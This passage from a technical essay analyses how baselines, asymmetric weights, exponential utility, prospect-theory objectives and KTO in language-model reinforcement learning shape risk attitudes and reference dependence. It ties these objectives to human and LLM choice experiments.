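This variation fits Niu and colleagues' finding of instability. On a prompt that a model solves 95% of the time, a right answer has an advantage of about +0.05 with the group mean and +0.5 with the fixed baseline. The fixed baseline therefore keeps strongly reinforcing whichever right answers the model happens to draw, even when there is little left to learn. A fixed baseline may help a model that trains with small groups and fails most of the time, and hurt one that trains for longer or starts with higher accuracy. Neither experiment varied these conditions separately, so this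 explanation is a guess. In both experiments, the baseline affected how well training worked but did not change which answer the average update favoured.

### Is the group-relative advantage biased?

Another objection to the group mean is statistical. Garg and colleagues point out that the mean falls below the policy's true average reward in about half of all groups, which makes the advantages in those groups too high. In the other half, the mean is too high and the advantages are too low, so the errors cancel on average.

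The bias that *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* finds in mixed groups does not appear in the average update either. The table shows why for groups of eight responses to a prompt with a 5% success rate, where the true advantage is the reward minus 0.05.

| Answer | True advantage | Chance that its group is mixed | Average advantage in mixed groups | Average advantage in all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
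| Right | +0.95 | almost 100% | +0.83 | +0.83 |
| Wrong | −0.05 | 30% | −0.145 | −0.044 |

In mixed groups, wrong answers get on average almost three times the penalty they should. But 70% of wrong answers are in all-wrong groups, where they get no penalty. Over all groups, the average advantages for right and wrong answers are both exactly 7/8 of their true values, the usual factor when a response is included in its own baseline.

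If the trainer discards the unanimous groups and replaces them with groups from other prompts, the relative weights of the prompts stay the same. If the trainer resamples the same prompt until a mixed group appears, a prompt with a 5% success rate gets about three times its former weight, because only a third of its groups are mixed. The best policy on that prompt still doesn't change. The paper itself states that the error is zero on average over all groups, which is the average that determines the direction of training.

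The paper's correction is still of interest because it compares each group's success rate with a value that moves with the model's history. This value, called the difficulty anchor, is a running estimate of the model's accuracy. When a group's success rate is below the anchor, the correction increases the advantages of right answers and shrinks those of wrong ones, and it does the opposite when the rate is above the anchor. The multiplier is a constant times e^(+d) or e^(−d), where d is the distance between the success rate and the anchor.

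For a prompt with a success rate of 0.3 and a large group, an anchor of 0.5 multiplies the weight of right answers by 1.22 and that of wrong answers by 0.82, which raises the prompt's total weight to 1.10. An anchor of 0.1 swaps the two factors and lowers the total to 0.94. A model's past accuracy can therefore affect which prompts it improves on when it can't improve on all of them, but training favors right answers over wrong ones wherever the anchor is set.

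Adding the correction to GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on five mathematics tests from 46.5% to 48.7%, and an 8-billion-parameter model's from 49.6% to 52.5%. These gains don't confirm the bias, because changing the prompts' weights can help for other reasons. With anchors fixed at 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, the smaller model averaged 47.8% to 48.1%, so most of its gain didn't depend on tracking the model's history.

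### Unequal weights on right-or-wrong tasks

Suppose a trainer keeps the group mean as the baseline but multiplies every negative advantage by a number c. With c = 2, falling one point short of the mean counts twice as much as exceeding it by one point. This ratio is close to Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25 for human loss aversion. KTO, a training method modelled on prospect theory, also has separate weights for desirable and undesirable responses.

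On a right-or-wrong prompt with success rate p, a right answer's advantage averages 1 − p in a large group and a wrong answer's averages −p, which becomes −cp. Making right answers likelier means making wrong ones rarer at the same rate, so the two parts of the average update add up to

(1 − p)∇p + cp∇p = [1 + (c − 1)p]∇p

The effective objective is the function of p whose slope is the bracket:

p + (c − 1)p²/2

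Using a smaller group only multiplies the whole expression by (G − 1)/G, because right answers never score below the group mean and wrong answers never score above it.

For any positive c, the objective increases with p all the way to p = 1, so the best policy on a single prompt is unchanged. Across prompts, a c above 1 gives more weight to those the model has mostly solved. With c = 2, a prompt at 90% accuracy has a weight of 1.9 and one at 10% has a weight of 1.1. Suppose an update would raise accuracy on the harder prompt from 10% to 20% and lower it on the easier one from 90% to 82%. Average accuracy would rise, but the objective would gain 0.115 on the harder prompt and lose 0.149 on the easier one, so training would discourage the update.

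As with division by the group's spread, this changes the weights of prompts without creating a reference point.

### Experiments with unequal weights

Yu and colleagues tested unequal weights on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using groups of eight responses to math problems graded right or wrong. One version multiplied the advantages of right answers by 10, and another divided them by 10. Dividing by 10 is equivalent to setting c = 10 with smaller steps.

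Dividing by 10 gave better results than standard GRPO on all three tests, and its lead in pass@k grew with the number of samples k. It also made the model's answers more varied during training, whereas they became less varied under standard GRPO. Multiplying by 10 reduced variety fastest and gave the worst results on two of the tests when k was above 16.

The effective objective doesn't predict this pattern. With c = 10, a prompt at 90% has 4.8 times the weight of one at 10%, so training should have favoured easy problems. Yet Yu and colleagues found significant gains on AIME 2025, the hardest test. The extra variety is a more likely cause, because when negative advantages dominate, each update raises the logits of responses that the policy didn't sample, including rare correct ones.

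It also raises the logits of wrong answers that the model did not sample. Late in training, the version with c = 10 became unstable, and the number of problems it never solved suddenly increased. Yu and colleagues suggest that wrong answers with high probability had displaced the right ones.

The full method, A-GRAE (Asymmetric Group Relative Advantage Estimation), therefore relaxes the asymmetry as the model improves. It multiplies positive advantages by the batch's average reward divided by a constant α, with this factor capped at 1. It also shifts weight from easy to hard prompts as the average reward rises. The table compares A-GRAE with GRPO and W-REINFORCE, an earlier method that also gives right answers less weight.

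| Test | Samples per problem | Untrained | GRPO | W-REINFORCE | GRPO with A-GRAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 6.1 | 10.3 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| AMC23 | 1 | 40.6 | 60.2 | 62.0 | 62.6 |
| AMC23 | 256 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| MATH | 1 | 63.4 | 76.5 | 76.6 | 78.3 |
| MATH | 256 | 96.3 | 95.0 | 96.7 | 96.5 |

The AIME test has only 30 problems, so the rise from 46.7% to 56.7% means three more problems solved at least once. W-REINFORCE did as well with 256 samples, which suggests that the lower weight on right answers accounts for that gain. A-GRAE did better than W-REINFORCE on single answers. When Yu and colleagues tested its parts separately, most of the single-answer improvement came from the changing weights on easy and hard prompts.

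### Unequal weights with noisy payoffs

The result changes when an option's payoff varies by chance. Suppose c = 2, and an agent chooses between a sure payoff of −0.2 and a gamble with equal chances of +1 and −1. The gamble has the higher average payoff, so a reward maximizer takes it. The table shows each option's average advantage after negative advantages are doubled.

| Baseline | Sure −0.2 | Gamble | Favoured choice |
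|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | +1.8 | +2.0 | gamble |
| 0 | −0.4 | −0.5 | sure −0.2 |
| +2 | −4.4 | −4.0 | gamble |

Doubling losses penalizes the gamble relative to the sure payoff only when the baseline lies between the gamble's outcomes. With a baseline of 0, winning counts as +1 and losing as −2, so the gamble averages −0.5, while a sure payoff equal to the baseline gets 0. With a baseline of −2, both of the gamble's outcomes are gains, so neither is doubled. With a baseline of +2, every outcome of both options is a loss and is doubled.

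Learning is reference-dependent here because moving the baseline reverses the choice that training favours, even though the payoffs and probabilities are the same in every row. The neutrality proof doesn't apply because the doubling makes the update non-linear in the reward. A trainer could accidentally cause such a shift, for example by subtracting the average reward of a whole batch instead of one group's. If the other prompts in the batch usually earned about −2, the agent would learn to gamble, but if they usually earned about 0, it would learn to take the sure −0.2. With equal weights, it would learn to gamble in either batch.

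When the baseline is the group mean, the reference point shifts with the policy's own results, so the learned choice can depend on the policy's initial behavior. For example, if the sure payoff is changed to −0.3 and the groups are large, a policy that almost always takes the sure payoff has a baseline near −0.3. Relative to that baseline, the gamble counts as +1.3 when it wins and −1.4 when it loses (a loss of 0.7, doubled), which averages −0.05. The sure payoff counts as 0, so the policy keeps taking it. A policy that almost always gambles has a baseline near 0. The sure payoff then counts as −0.6 (a loss of 0.3, doubled) and the gamble averages −0.5, so the policy keeps gambling.

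Training leads to the sure payoff if the policy starts out gambling less than a third of the time, and to the gamble if it starts out gambling more often than that. With equal weights, it would learn to gamble in both cases, because the gamble's average payoff of 0 is higher than the sure payoff of −0.3. Here, training compares each reward with the policy's own average and gives extra weight to shortfalls, much as Kahneman and Tversky's respondents did with the sum they had just received.

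The opposite asymmetry encourages risk. With c = 0.5, the even gamble around the baseline averages +0.25, so training would favor it even if it slightly lowered the average payoff. A-GRAE's asymmetry changes during training. With α = 0.5, losses would weigh 2.5 times as much as gains when the batch's average reward was 0.2, and the same as gains once it reached 0.5. On noisy payoffs, such a rule would discourage gambles around the baseline while the model was doing badly and stop as it improved. Yu and colleagues trained only on right-or-wrong answers, so their experiments don't test this prediction.

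## Training objectives designed to be risk-seeking or reference-dependent

In most of the cases so far, the risk attitude or reference point was a side effect of a choice about noise, scale or prompt difficulty, but some researchers build these features in on purpose. One objective, based on exponential utility, makes the agent risk-seeking and has no reference point. Another is prospect theory's own objective, with a reference point that the designer sets. The fine-tuning method KTO uses a curve shaped like prospect theory's but applies it to something other than payoffs.

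### Exponential utility

Reinforcement learning often makes a language model repeat the few solutions it already favours. To counter this, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, gave rare good answers more weight. Their method, RS-GRPO, replaces the average reward on a prompt with

J = (1/β) · ln(average of e^(βr))

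where r is a response's reward and β is a constant. Because e^(βr) grows faster and faster as r rises, a positive β gives high rewards more than their proportional share. As β approaches 0, J becomes the ordinary average, and as β grows without limit, J approaches the highest reward the policy can obtain. A negative β makes the policy cautious. For a group of G responses, the advantage is

A_i = (1/β) · (e^(βr_i) / mean(e^(βr_1), …, e^(βr_G)) − 1)

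Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, β is 2 and 10% of the group's answers are right. The exponentials are 7.39 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and their mean is 1.64. A right answer then gets (7.39/1.64 − 1)/2 = 1.75, and a wrong one gets (1/1.64 − 1)/2 = −0.19.

| Success rate | Right answer, mean-centred | Wrong answer, mean-centred | Right answer, β = 2 | Wrong answer, β = 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
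| 10% | +0.9 | −0.1 | +1.75 | −0.19 | 1.95 |
| 50% | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.38 | −0.38 | 0.76 |
| 90% | +0.1 | −0.9 | +0.05 | −0.43 | 0.47 |

In each row, both advantages are the mean-centred ones multiplied by the same factor. Yu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring More, Reasoning Better*, prove that this holds for every group with rewards of 0 and 1. On right-or-wrong tasks, RS-GRPO therefore changes only the weight of each prompt, and the best answer to each stays the same. Dividing by the group's spread also changes only the weights. It gives equal weight to prompts with success rates of 10% and 90%, whereas RS-GRPO with β = 2 gives the harder prompt about four times the weight of the easier one.

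Adding a constant to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. If all rewards rise by 10, every exponential, including those in the mean, is multiplied by e^(10β), and the factor cancels. Changing the scale does matter, because doubling every reward affects the policy's preferences in the same way as doubling β.

### A taste for risk at every level of payoff

The method is risk-seeking only when an option's payoff varies by chance. With rewards counted in hundreds and β = 2, the even gamble on 100 or 0 is worth ½ · ln((7.39 + 1)/2) = 0.72 in a large group. The policy therefore prefers it to any sure payoff below 72, including the sure 50, even though the gamble pays only 50 on average. If every payoff rises by 1,000, the gamble is worth 1,072. If every payoff instead falls by 100, the gamble pays 0 or −100 and is worth −28, so the policy still prefers it to a sure −50.

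An agent with this objective would gamble whether the question described gains or losses, unlike most of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents. Its choices would be the same whether or not its trainer included the starting bonus in the reward. With most other curved utilities, including the bonus changes how much risk the agent accepts.

Deliberate risk-seeking also differs from the skew preference caused by dividing advantages by their standard deviation. With β = 2, a gamble that pays +1 nine times out of ten and −100 otherwise is worth 0.95, so the policy prefers it to a safe 0 even in large groups, where standardized advantages would teach it to choose the safe 0. The policy also takes the reverse gamble, which pays +100 one time in ten and −1 otherwise, and which standardization in small groups teaches a policy to refuse.

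Small groups weaken the intended risk-seeking. In a group of two, the formula reduces to (1/β) · tanh(β(r_1 − r_2)/2), which treats a lead and an equal shortfall symmetrically. The even gamble on 100 or 0 is then worth exactly 50 to the policy, so the policy is no longer risk-seeking on this gamble. In groups of eight, the gamble is worth about 67. The weakening has the same cause as with the group's standard deviation. A win raises the mean of the exponentials, so the formula divides the largest rewards by the largest divisors.

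### What the exponential advantage does in practice

Jiang and colleagues first tested the method on a bandit with 100 arms, each with a fixed reward. The best arm gave a reward of 1. The policy started concentrated around another arm, which gave 0.6, more than its neighbours. Training settled on the 0.6 arm when β was below 4, including at 0, and on the best arm when β was 4 or more.

Every arm in this task has a fixed reward, so there is no risk, and the best arm is the same for every β. The exponential changes the path of training. In the earlier example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the ordinary gradient at first pushed up the middle response's logit more than the best one's. With β = 1, the pushes are about 0.04 for the middle response and 0.20 for the best one, so the best response gains from the first step.

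Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough β always makes the best action more likely in the next step. Any β above ln(1/q)/Δ is enough, where q is the best action's current probability and Δ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards. With q = 1% and Δ = 0.4, this threshold is 11.5. But beyond some point, a larger β slows learning, because the formula divides every advantage by β.

They then trained five language models on mathematics problems. The GRPO baseline used mean-centred advantages. The table gives averages over six tests for three of the models. The first number in each pair is the accuracy of a single answer, and the second is the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts.

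| Model | Untrained | GRPO | RS-GRPO, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

The gains are larger with 32 attempts than with one, as the extra weight on hard prompts would suggest. On 8% of problems, the 7-billion-parameter model sometimes succeeded after RS-GRPO training but never after GRPO training, while the reverse was true for 3%. The RS-GRPO model also made occasional mistakes on problems that the GRPO model always got right. Two methods that train directly for the best of several samples scored 51.0 and 49.8 on this model with 32 attempts, compared with 48.3 for RS-GRPO, but only 26.2 and 26.3 with a single answer. Five of the six tests have only 30 or 40 problems, so small differences on any one of them mean little.

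Because the rewards were 0 or 1, the experiments show the benefit of new prompt weights and more varied answers, but not whether the trained models would accept a lower average reward for a chance at a high one.

### Changing β within a response

Jiang and colleagues also tried lowering β during training and setting it higher for hard prompts, but no schedule gave better single answers than a constant β of 2. Yu, Zuo and colleagues instead vary β within each response. Their method, StepRS-GRPO, is for diffusion language models, which start from fully masked text and uncover several tokens at a time. β is highest when a block of text is fully masked and falls linearly towards half that value as the model uncovers the block.

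For the 4-billion-parameter model, β falls from 1.5 towards 0.75 across a block. If 10% of a group's answers are right, the mean-centred advantage is multiplied by 1.72 for the first tokens, and this factor falls towards 1.34 for the last ones. If 90% are right, the factor rises from 0.56 towards 0.74. Training therefore puts more weight on early tokens when most answers are wrong and on later tokens when most are right. The masked fraction adjusts these weights, but it is not a reference point against which payoffs count as gains or losses.

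On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with this method got 9.6% and 8.3% of single answers right, versus 3.9% and 2.4% when trained with mean-centred advantages. With 64 attempts, its lead was about 10.0 and 6.7 points, or three and two problems out of 30. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the lead was only 1 to 2 points on single answers but about 9 to 10 points with 64 attempts. The lead persisted when the researchers matched the overall size of the advantages, so larger steps alone don't explain it.

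The sizes of these gains are uncertain because Yu, Zuo and colleagues chose the schedules and the saved versions of each model using results on the same tests. Their error bars also show only the variation across repeated samples from one trained model, not across repeated training runs.

### An explicit reference point

Unlike the exponential objective, an objective based on prospect theory has a reference point and decision weights, which distort probabilities. In Lepel and Barakat's version, the trainer adds up an episode's rewards and values the total with prospect theory's curve, centred on a reference x0.

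If probabilities are left undistorted, the training rule is REINFORCE with the return replaced by the value of the return relative to x0. If they are distorted, an episode's weight also depends on the probability that the current policy does better. To estimate these probabilities, the algorithm samples a second batch of episodes and sorts them by value. If the distortion exaggerates the probability of rare successes, the part of a gain that few other episodes reach counts for more.

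Unlike an ordinary baseline, x0 doesn't cancel, because it is subtracted before the curve is applied. Lepel and Barakat prove that their gradient estimates approach the true gradient as the batches grow. But the objective can have several peaks, so they guarantee only that training approaches a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be the best policy.

### Why the agent may need its running total

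Suppose an agent has one decision left in an episode. It can take a sure 50 or a gamble with equal chances of 100 and 0. The reference for the whole episode is 100, and the agent uses Tversky and Kahneman's value curve but weights outcomes by their actual probabilities.

| Earned so far | Final total, sure option | Final total, gamble | Value of sure option | Value of gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
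| 0 | 50 | 100 or 0 | −70.4 | −64.7 | gamble |
| 100 | 150 | 200 or 100 | 31.3 | 28.8 | sure option |

The remaining options are identical in both rows, but the best choice differs. A policy whose only input is the current situation must act the same way in both. Lepel and Barakat prove that adding the total earned so far and the time step to the policy's input is enough. No further detail about the past can improve the objective.

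This need for memory does not prove that an agent has a reference point, because an agent with a fixed concave utility may also choose differently when rich and when poor. Lepel and Barakat cite a result that, under expected utility, only linear and exponential utilities guarantee that a policy can ignore its running total. Past earnings add the same amount to every remaining outcome, and under exponential utility adding a constant to every outcome does not change their ranking.

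Distorting probabilities can even make it best to choose actions at random. In one of their examples, action A always gives a reward of 1, and action B gives 1.5 or 0 with equal probability. The distortion treats a 10% chance as if it were 50%, and a 50% chance as if it were 72%. Always choosing A has a value of 1, and always choosing B has a value of 1.08. Choosing B a fifth of the time has a value of 1.19, because the reward of 1.5 then has a 10% chance, which the distortion exaggerates most. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a finite task of this kind always has an optimal policy that doesn't choose at random.

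### Gains, losses and a trading agent

In their simplest experiment, Lepel and Barakat trained policies on two bandits. In the first, a safe action gives a reward of 2, and a risky one gives 5 or 0 with equal probability. The second has the same rewards with the signs reversed. They set the reference at 0 and compared the prospect-theory objective with average reward and with a risk-averse exponential utility.

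| Objective | Gains: 2, or 5 and 0 | Losses: −2, or −5 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | risky | safe |
| Risk-averse exponential | safe | safe |
| Prospect theory, reference 0 | safe | risky |

Only the prospect-theory agent reproduced the human pattern of caution over gains and risk-taking over losses. Its value curve has an exponent of 0.6, which makes the safe gain worth 1.52 and the risky one 1.31 even without distorted probabilities. The order reverses for losses.

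However, the payoffs differ between the two bandits, so a fixed utility with a bend at 0 would lead to the same choices. With the same value curve, moving the reference from 0 to 5 in the first bandit turns the sure 2 into a loss of 3, worth −4.8. The risky action is worth −3.3, so the agent would learn to take the risk even though the payoffs are unchanged.

Lepel and Barakat varied the reference in a separate experiment that trained agents to trade Bitcoin on historical prices. A lower reference led to higher scores on the prospect-theory objective. This is weak evidence of changed behaviour, because lowering the reference turns losses into gains and raises the score even if the agent makes the same trades. Comparing the agents' trades under different references would be a better test of whether their behaviour changed.

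Each trained agent has only one x0, but a policy that receives its running total could still change its choices after training. If a tester reported a false total, the agent could switch from the sure 50 to the gamble even though its actual payoffs had not changed.

### KTO

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) is named after the psychologists who developed prospect theory, but its treatment of payoffs has the weakest connection to that theory of the objectives discussed here. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed it to fine-tune language models on responses that people have marked as desirable or undesirable. Training uses a fixed set of these labelled responses, so the model doesn't have to generate new ones.

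For each labelled response, the method computes how much more likely the model has become to write it:

m = ln(probability under the current model / probability under the reference model)

The reference model is an earlier copy of the model being trained, as in GRPO. KTO's reference point is a separate number, z0, which is the average of m over responses the current model would write. z0 is zero at the start of training if the two models are the same, and grows as they diverge. Computing it exactly would be slow, so the trainer pairs each prompt with the response to a different prompt in the same small batch, averages m over these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative result with 0.

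With σ as the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest in the middle, the value of a response is

λ_D · σ(β(m − z0)) if it is desirable

λ_U · σ(β(z0 − m)) if it is undesirable

Training increases the average of these values. The constants λ_D and λ_U weight desirable and undesirable examples, and β controls how quickly the curve flattens. The trainer treats z0 as a fixed number in each update, so training cannot raise these values by changing z0 directly.

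The flattening reduces the influence of responses whose m is far from z0. With β = 0.1, a response affects the update most when m equals z0. When m is 20 above or below z0, the effect falls to 42% of that maximum, and at a distance of 50 it falls to under 3%. The method therefore largely ignores desirable responses that the model has already learned and those that are extremely hard to learn, some of which may be mislabelled.

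Moving z0 changes these strengths. If z0 rises from 0 to 20, the effect of a response with m = 20 rises from 42% to full strength, and the effect of one with m = 0 falls from full strength to 42%. But whatever the value of z0, desirable examples always push a response's probability up and undesirable ones always push it down, whereas a baseline can change the sign of an advantage.

### Does KTO teach human risk attitudes?

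KTO applies its curve to changes in a response's probability, not to money or other payoffs. Suppose a response recommends the gamble that pays +1 nine times out of ten and −100 otherwise, and an annotator marks it as desirable when the gamble wins and undesirable when it loses. The net push on the response's probability is then proportional to 0.9 · λ_D − 0.1 · λ_U, where λ_D and λ_U are the weights on desirable and undesirable examples. With equal weights, training makes the recommendation more common, and it would do so even if the loss were a million. The same would happen if undesirable examples counted 2.25 times as much, like losses on Tversky and Kahneman's curve. They would have to count more than nine times as much for training to make the recommendation less common.

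The weights on desirable and undesirable examples are both 1 by default and don't have to reflect human loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, which is the reverse of loss aversion. Total weight here is the weight per example times the number of examples. For tasks such as preventing toxic answers, they suggest giving undesirable examples more weight.

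They measured how well models answer questions after training with KTO, altered versions of KTO, or DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), a common method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The table gives accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and on a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

| Training method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
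|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without z0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a curve that is concave everywhere | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with half weight on desirable examples | 47.0 | 30.5 |

The S-shape and the reference point both helped here. Training with a straight line probably collapsed because the line never flattens, so training keeps pushing on every example however far the model has already moved. The last row, where undesirable examples count twice as much as desirable ones, is the closest to human loss aversion, and it did much worse than equal weights on both tests.

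Ethayarajh and colleagues use prospect theory to describe the person who judges the text. The model learns to produce text that such a person would value, which doesn't require the model itself to have human risk attitudes. They add that people almost certainly judge text differently from monetary gambles.

Later work has mostly continued to treat the method as a way to get better answers. *Safe at the Margins* (2025) used KTO to make a model safer in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, and describes z0 as a constant that serves only to control the flattening. It reports unstable rewards and gradients during training, identifies z0 as the suspected cause, and proposes a modified version of KTO. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) added prospect theory's distorted probabilities to KTO, DPO and GRPO. It reports that these versions, trained on old samples, can match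 training on fresh ones while running up to six times faster.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) measured the risk attitudes of fine-tuned models more directly. DPO and the other baselines changed these attitudes far less than training on written principles that describe a particular attitude to risk. Ethayarajh and colleagues place DPO in the same broad family of losses as KTO, so the result gives some reason to doubt that the shape of the loss carries over to a model's choices between gambles. But DPO's curve differs from KTO's. A proper test would train two copies of one model on the same labels, one with KTO's S-shaped curve and one with another curve, then offer both the same gambles. No such experiment seems to exist yet.

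### Which quantity is curved

| Design | Curved quantity | Centre of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| RS-GRPO | reward of a response | none, since shifting all rewards changes nothing |
| Prospect-theory policy gradient | total reward of an episode | x0, which the designer sets |
| KTO | change in a response's log-probability | z0, which moves as the model changes |

Of the three, only the prospect-theory policy gradient applies a curved value function to payoffs around an adjustable reference point. Someone training with KTO can still create such a point through the labels. For data with numerical scores, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest labelling scores above a threshold desirable and those below it undesirable. With a threshold of 40, the sure 50 is always desirable and the gamble on 100 or 0 is desirable half the time, so training with equal weights on desirable and undesirable examples favours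 the sure 50. Raising the threshold to 60 makes the sure 50 always undesirable, so training favours the gamble, which is still desirable half the time.

Here the reference dependence comes from the labelling rule, which records only whether a payoff exceeds the threshold. Ethayarajh and colleagues also suggest giving extreme scores more weight. If each example's weight were proportional to its distance from the threshold, the pushes would average +10 for both options at a threshold of 40 and −10 for both at 60. The labels would then no longer favour either option, wherever the trainer put the threshold.

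## Whether relative training shows up in the choices of the finished agent

Comparisons made in training affect a finished policy only through its parameters, so they usually give it at most a fixed attitude to risk. If the prompt doesn't indicate what the trainer compared the payoffs with, the policy will rank the same payoffs the same way each time.

### How a comparison can outlast training

More of the reference dependence can survive training if the prompt reveals the context. Suppose a trainer doubles every shortfall from the baseline, and uses a baseline of −2 for questions about one casino and 0 for questions about another. Both casinos offer the same choice between a sure −0.2 and an even chance of +1 or −1. As in the earlier example of unequal weights, training favours the gamble with the baseline of −2 and the sure payoff with the baseline of 0. If every prompt names the casino,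 the policy can learn a different choice for each, and a tester can later reverse its choice by changing only the name. If no prompt names the casino, the policy has to learn one preference for both.

Past rewards in the prompt can also supply a comparison value, as the running total does in Lepel and Barakat's method. A language model can use a list of earlier payoffs this way without any change to its parameters.

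A comparison made in training can also persist because the policy uses the same features in several contexts. Suppose a policy keeps one score for each slot machine and turns the scores of the machines on offer into probabilities. It trains on two pairs of machines, which pay 15 and 18 dollars in the first pair and 21 and 24 dollars in the second. On average, each update raises the better machine's score and lowers the worse one's by the same amount. The gap is 3 dollars in both pairs, so the two pairs end up with the same two scores. Once the policy picks the better machine in each pair 90% of the time, a tester offers it the 18-dollar and 21-dollar machines together for the first time. It picks the 18-dollar machine 90% of the time.

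Plain REINFORCE leads to the same choice, so subtracting the group mean doesn't cause this mistake. The policy has learned to maximize reward on every prompt it trained on, but no reward in training depended on whether 21 is more than 18. An algorithm that learned to predict each machine's payoff would choose correctly. So would a policy that saw the payoffs in its prompts and learned to take the larger number.

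### Rich and poor pairs in experiments on people

Psychologists use the same design to find out what people learn from rewards. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) had 60 people choose repeatedly between abstract symbols, which always appeared in the same four pairs. In one pair people could win 1 euro, in another they could win 10 cents, and in the other two they could lose those amounts. One symbol in each pair had a 75% chance of producing the win or loss, and the other had a 25% chance. Participants then chose a symbol from each of the 28 possible pairings of the eight symbols, without seeing any results.

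Many of the participants' choices didn't follow the average payoffs. The better symbol of the 10-cent winning pair earns 7.5 cents on average, and participants picked it 71% of the time it appeared. The worse symbol of the 1-euro winning pair earns 25 cents, but they picked it only 41% of the time. They also picked the better symbol of the 10-cent losing pair, which loses 2.5 cents on average, more often (56%) than the worse symbol of the 10-cent winning pair, which earns 2.5 cents (42%). The article prints these last two percentages in the opposite order to its description. All these rates cover choices against every other symbol, but the same reversals appeared when participants chose directly between the two symbols in each comparison.

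Bavard and colleagues compared several learning models. Their absolute model learns each symbol's average payoff in euros. Their relative model rescales every result from 0 to 1 within its pair, so winning 1 euro, winning 10 cents and avoiding a loss all count as 1. This combines centring, which makes an avoided loss count as a gain, with range adaptation, which puts small and large stakes on the same scale. A hybrid model mixes the two values, with a weight ω on the relative one. The table gives the values each model would eventually learn, with ω at 0.5.

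| Symbol | Absolute | Relative | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better, win 1 euro | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Worse, win 1 euro | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Better, win 10 cents | 0.075 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Worse, win 10 cents | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Better, lose 10 cents | −0.025 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Worse, lose 10 cents | −0.075 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Better, lose 1 euro | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Worse, lose 1 euro | −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

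The hybrid values reproduce both reversals, and the hybrid model fitted the choices best. The average ω in the final test was 0.50. It was 0.34 in the experiment where people saw only the result of the symbol they chose, and 0.58 in the one where they also saw the other symbol's result in half of the pairs. People with a higher ω did better during learning in the 10-cent pairs and worse in the final test.

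A fixed curved utility predicted the choices during learning as well as the hybrid model did. It failed to predict the choices in the final test, because no fixed utility that rises with money can rank an average loss above an average gain of this kind. The final test was therefore needed to distinguish a risk attitude from a reference point.

Bavard and colleagues suggest that the preference for the 7.5-cent symbol over the 25-cent one is a sign of range adaptation. Centring alone could also produce this preference if people subtracted each pair's average payoff, because the 7.5-cent symbol is 2.5 cents above its pair's average, while the 25-cent symbol is 25 cents below its own. Comparing the better symbols of the two winning pairs distinguishes the two explanations better, because full range adaptation gives those symbols equal value and centring does not.

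Later studies found similar reversals but explained them differently. In an experiment reported in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, 75 people chose between the better option of a losing pair and the worse option of a winning pair. They picked the one with the higher average payoff only 40% of the time. The paper's model, which adds an internal reward to the money, described the choices adequately, as did range adaptation.

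Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, propose a simpler explanation. People repeatedly pick the better option of a pair while they learn, and the repetition itself may make them favour it later. Wagner and colleagues ran nine new tasks with 351 people and reanalysed six older datasets, including both of Bavard and colleagues' experiments. A model that combined ordinary reward learning with a tendency to repeat choices outperformed every normalization model they tested. So even if people's choices in a new pairing look relative, that doesn't prove they learned relative values.

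### The same design inside a prompt

Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2025), in *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*, turned five such tasks into text for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. The models chose between slot machines named by letters. After each choice, the researchers added the payoffs of all the offered machines to the prompt, so the model always had the full history. They then offered the machines in new pairings and stopped adding payoffs. They ran every combination of task, model and prompt format 30 times, for a total of 1,200 runs.

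The standard format listed the payoffs, while the other also spelled out how the payoffs in each round compared. This raised accuracy during learning from 74.6% to 81.5%, but lowered it on the new pairings from 77.1% to 73.4%.

Hayes and colleagues measured the bias by counting how often the models chose the machine that had usually beaten its original partner. An ideal payoff maximizer sometimes makes this choice too, because that machine is often the better one.

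| Task | Ideal | Standard format | With comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins and losses of 10 cents or 1 euro | 62.5% | 64.3% | 77.6% |
| Points, 0 or 1 | 75.0% | 73.8% | 78.7% |
| Steady payoffs, about 12 to 39 dollars | 62.5% | 72.1% | 92.6% |
| Sets of two or three, about 8 to 92 dollars | 96.9% | 81.1% | 93.6% |
| Uncertain payoffs, 10 to 44 dollars | 50.0% | 57.7% | 72.1% |

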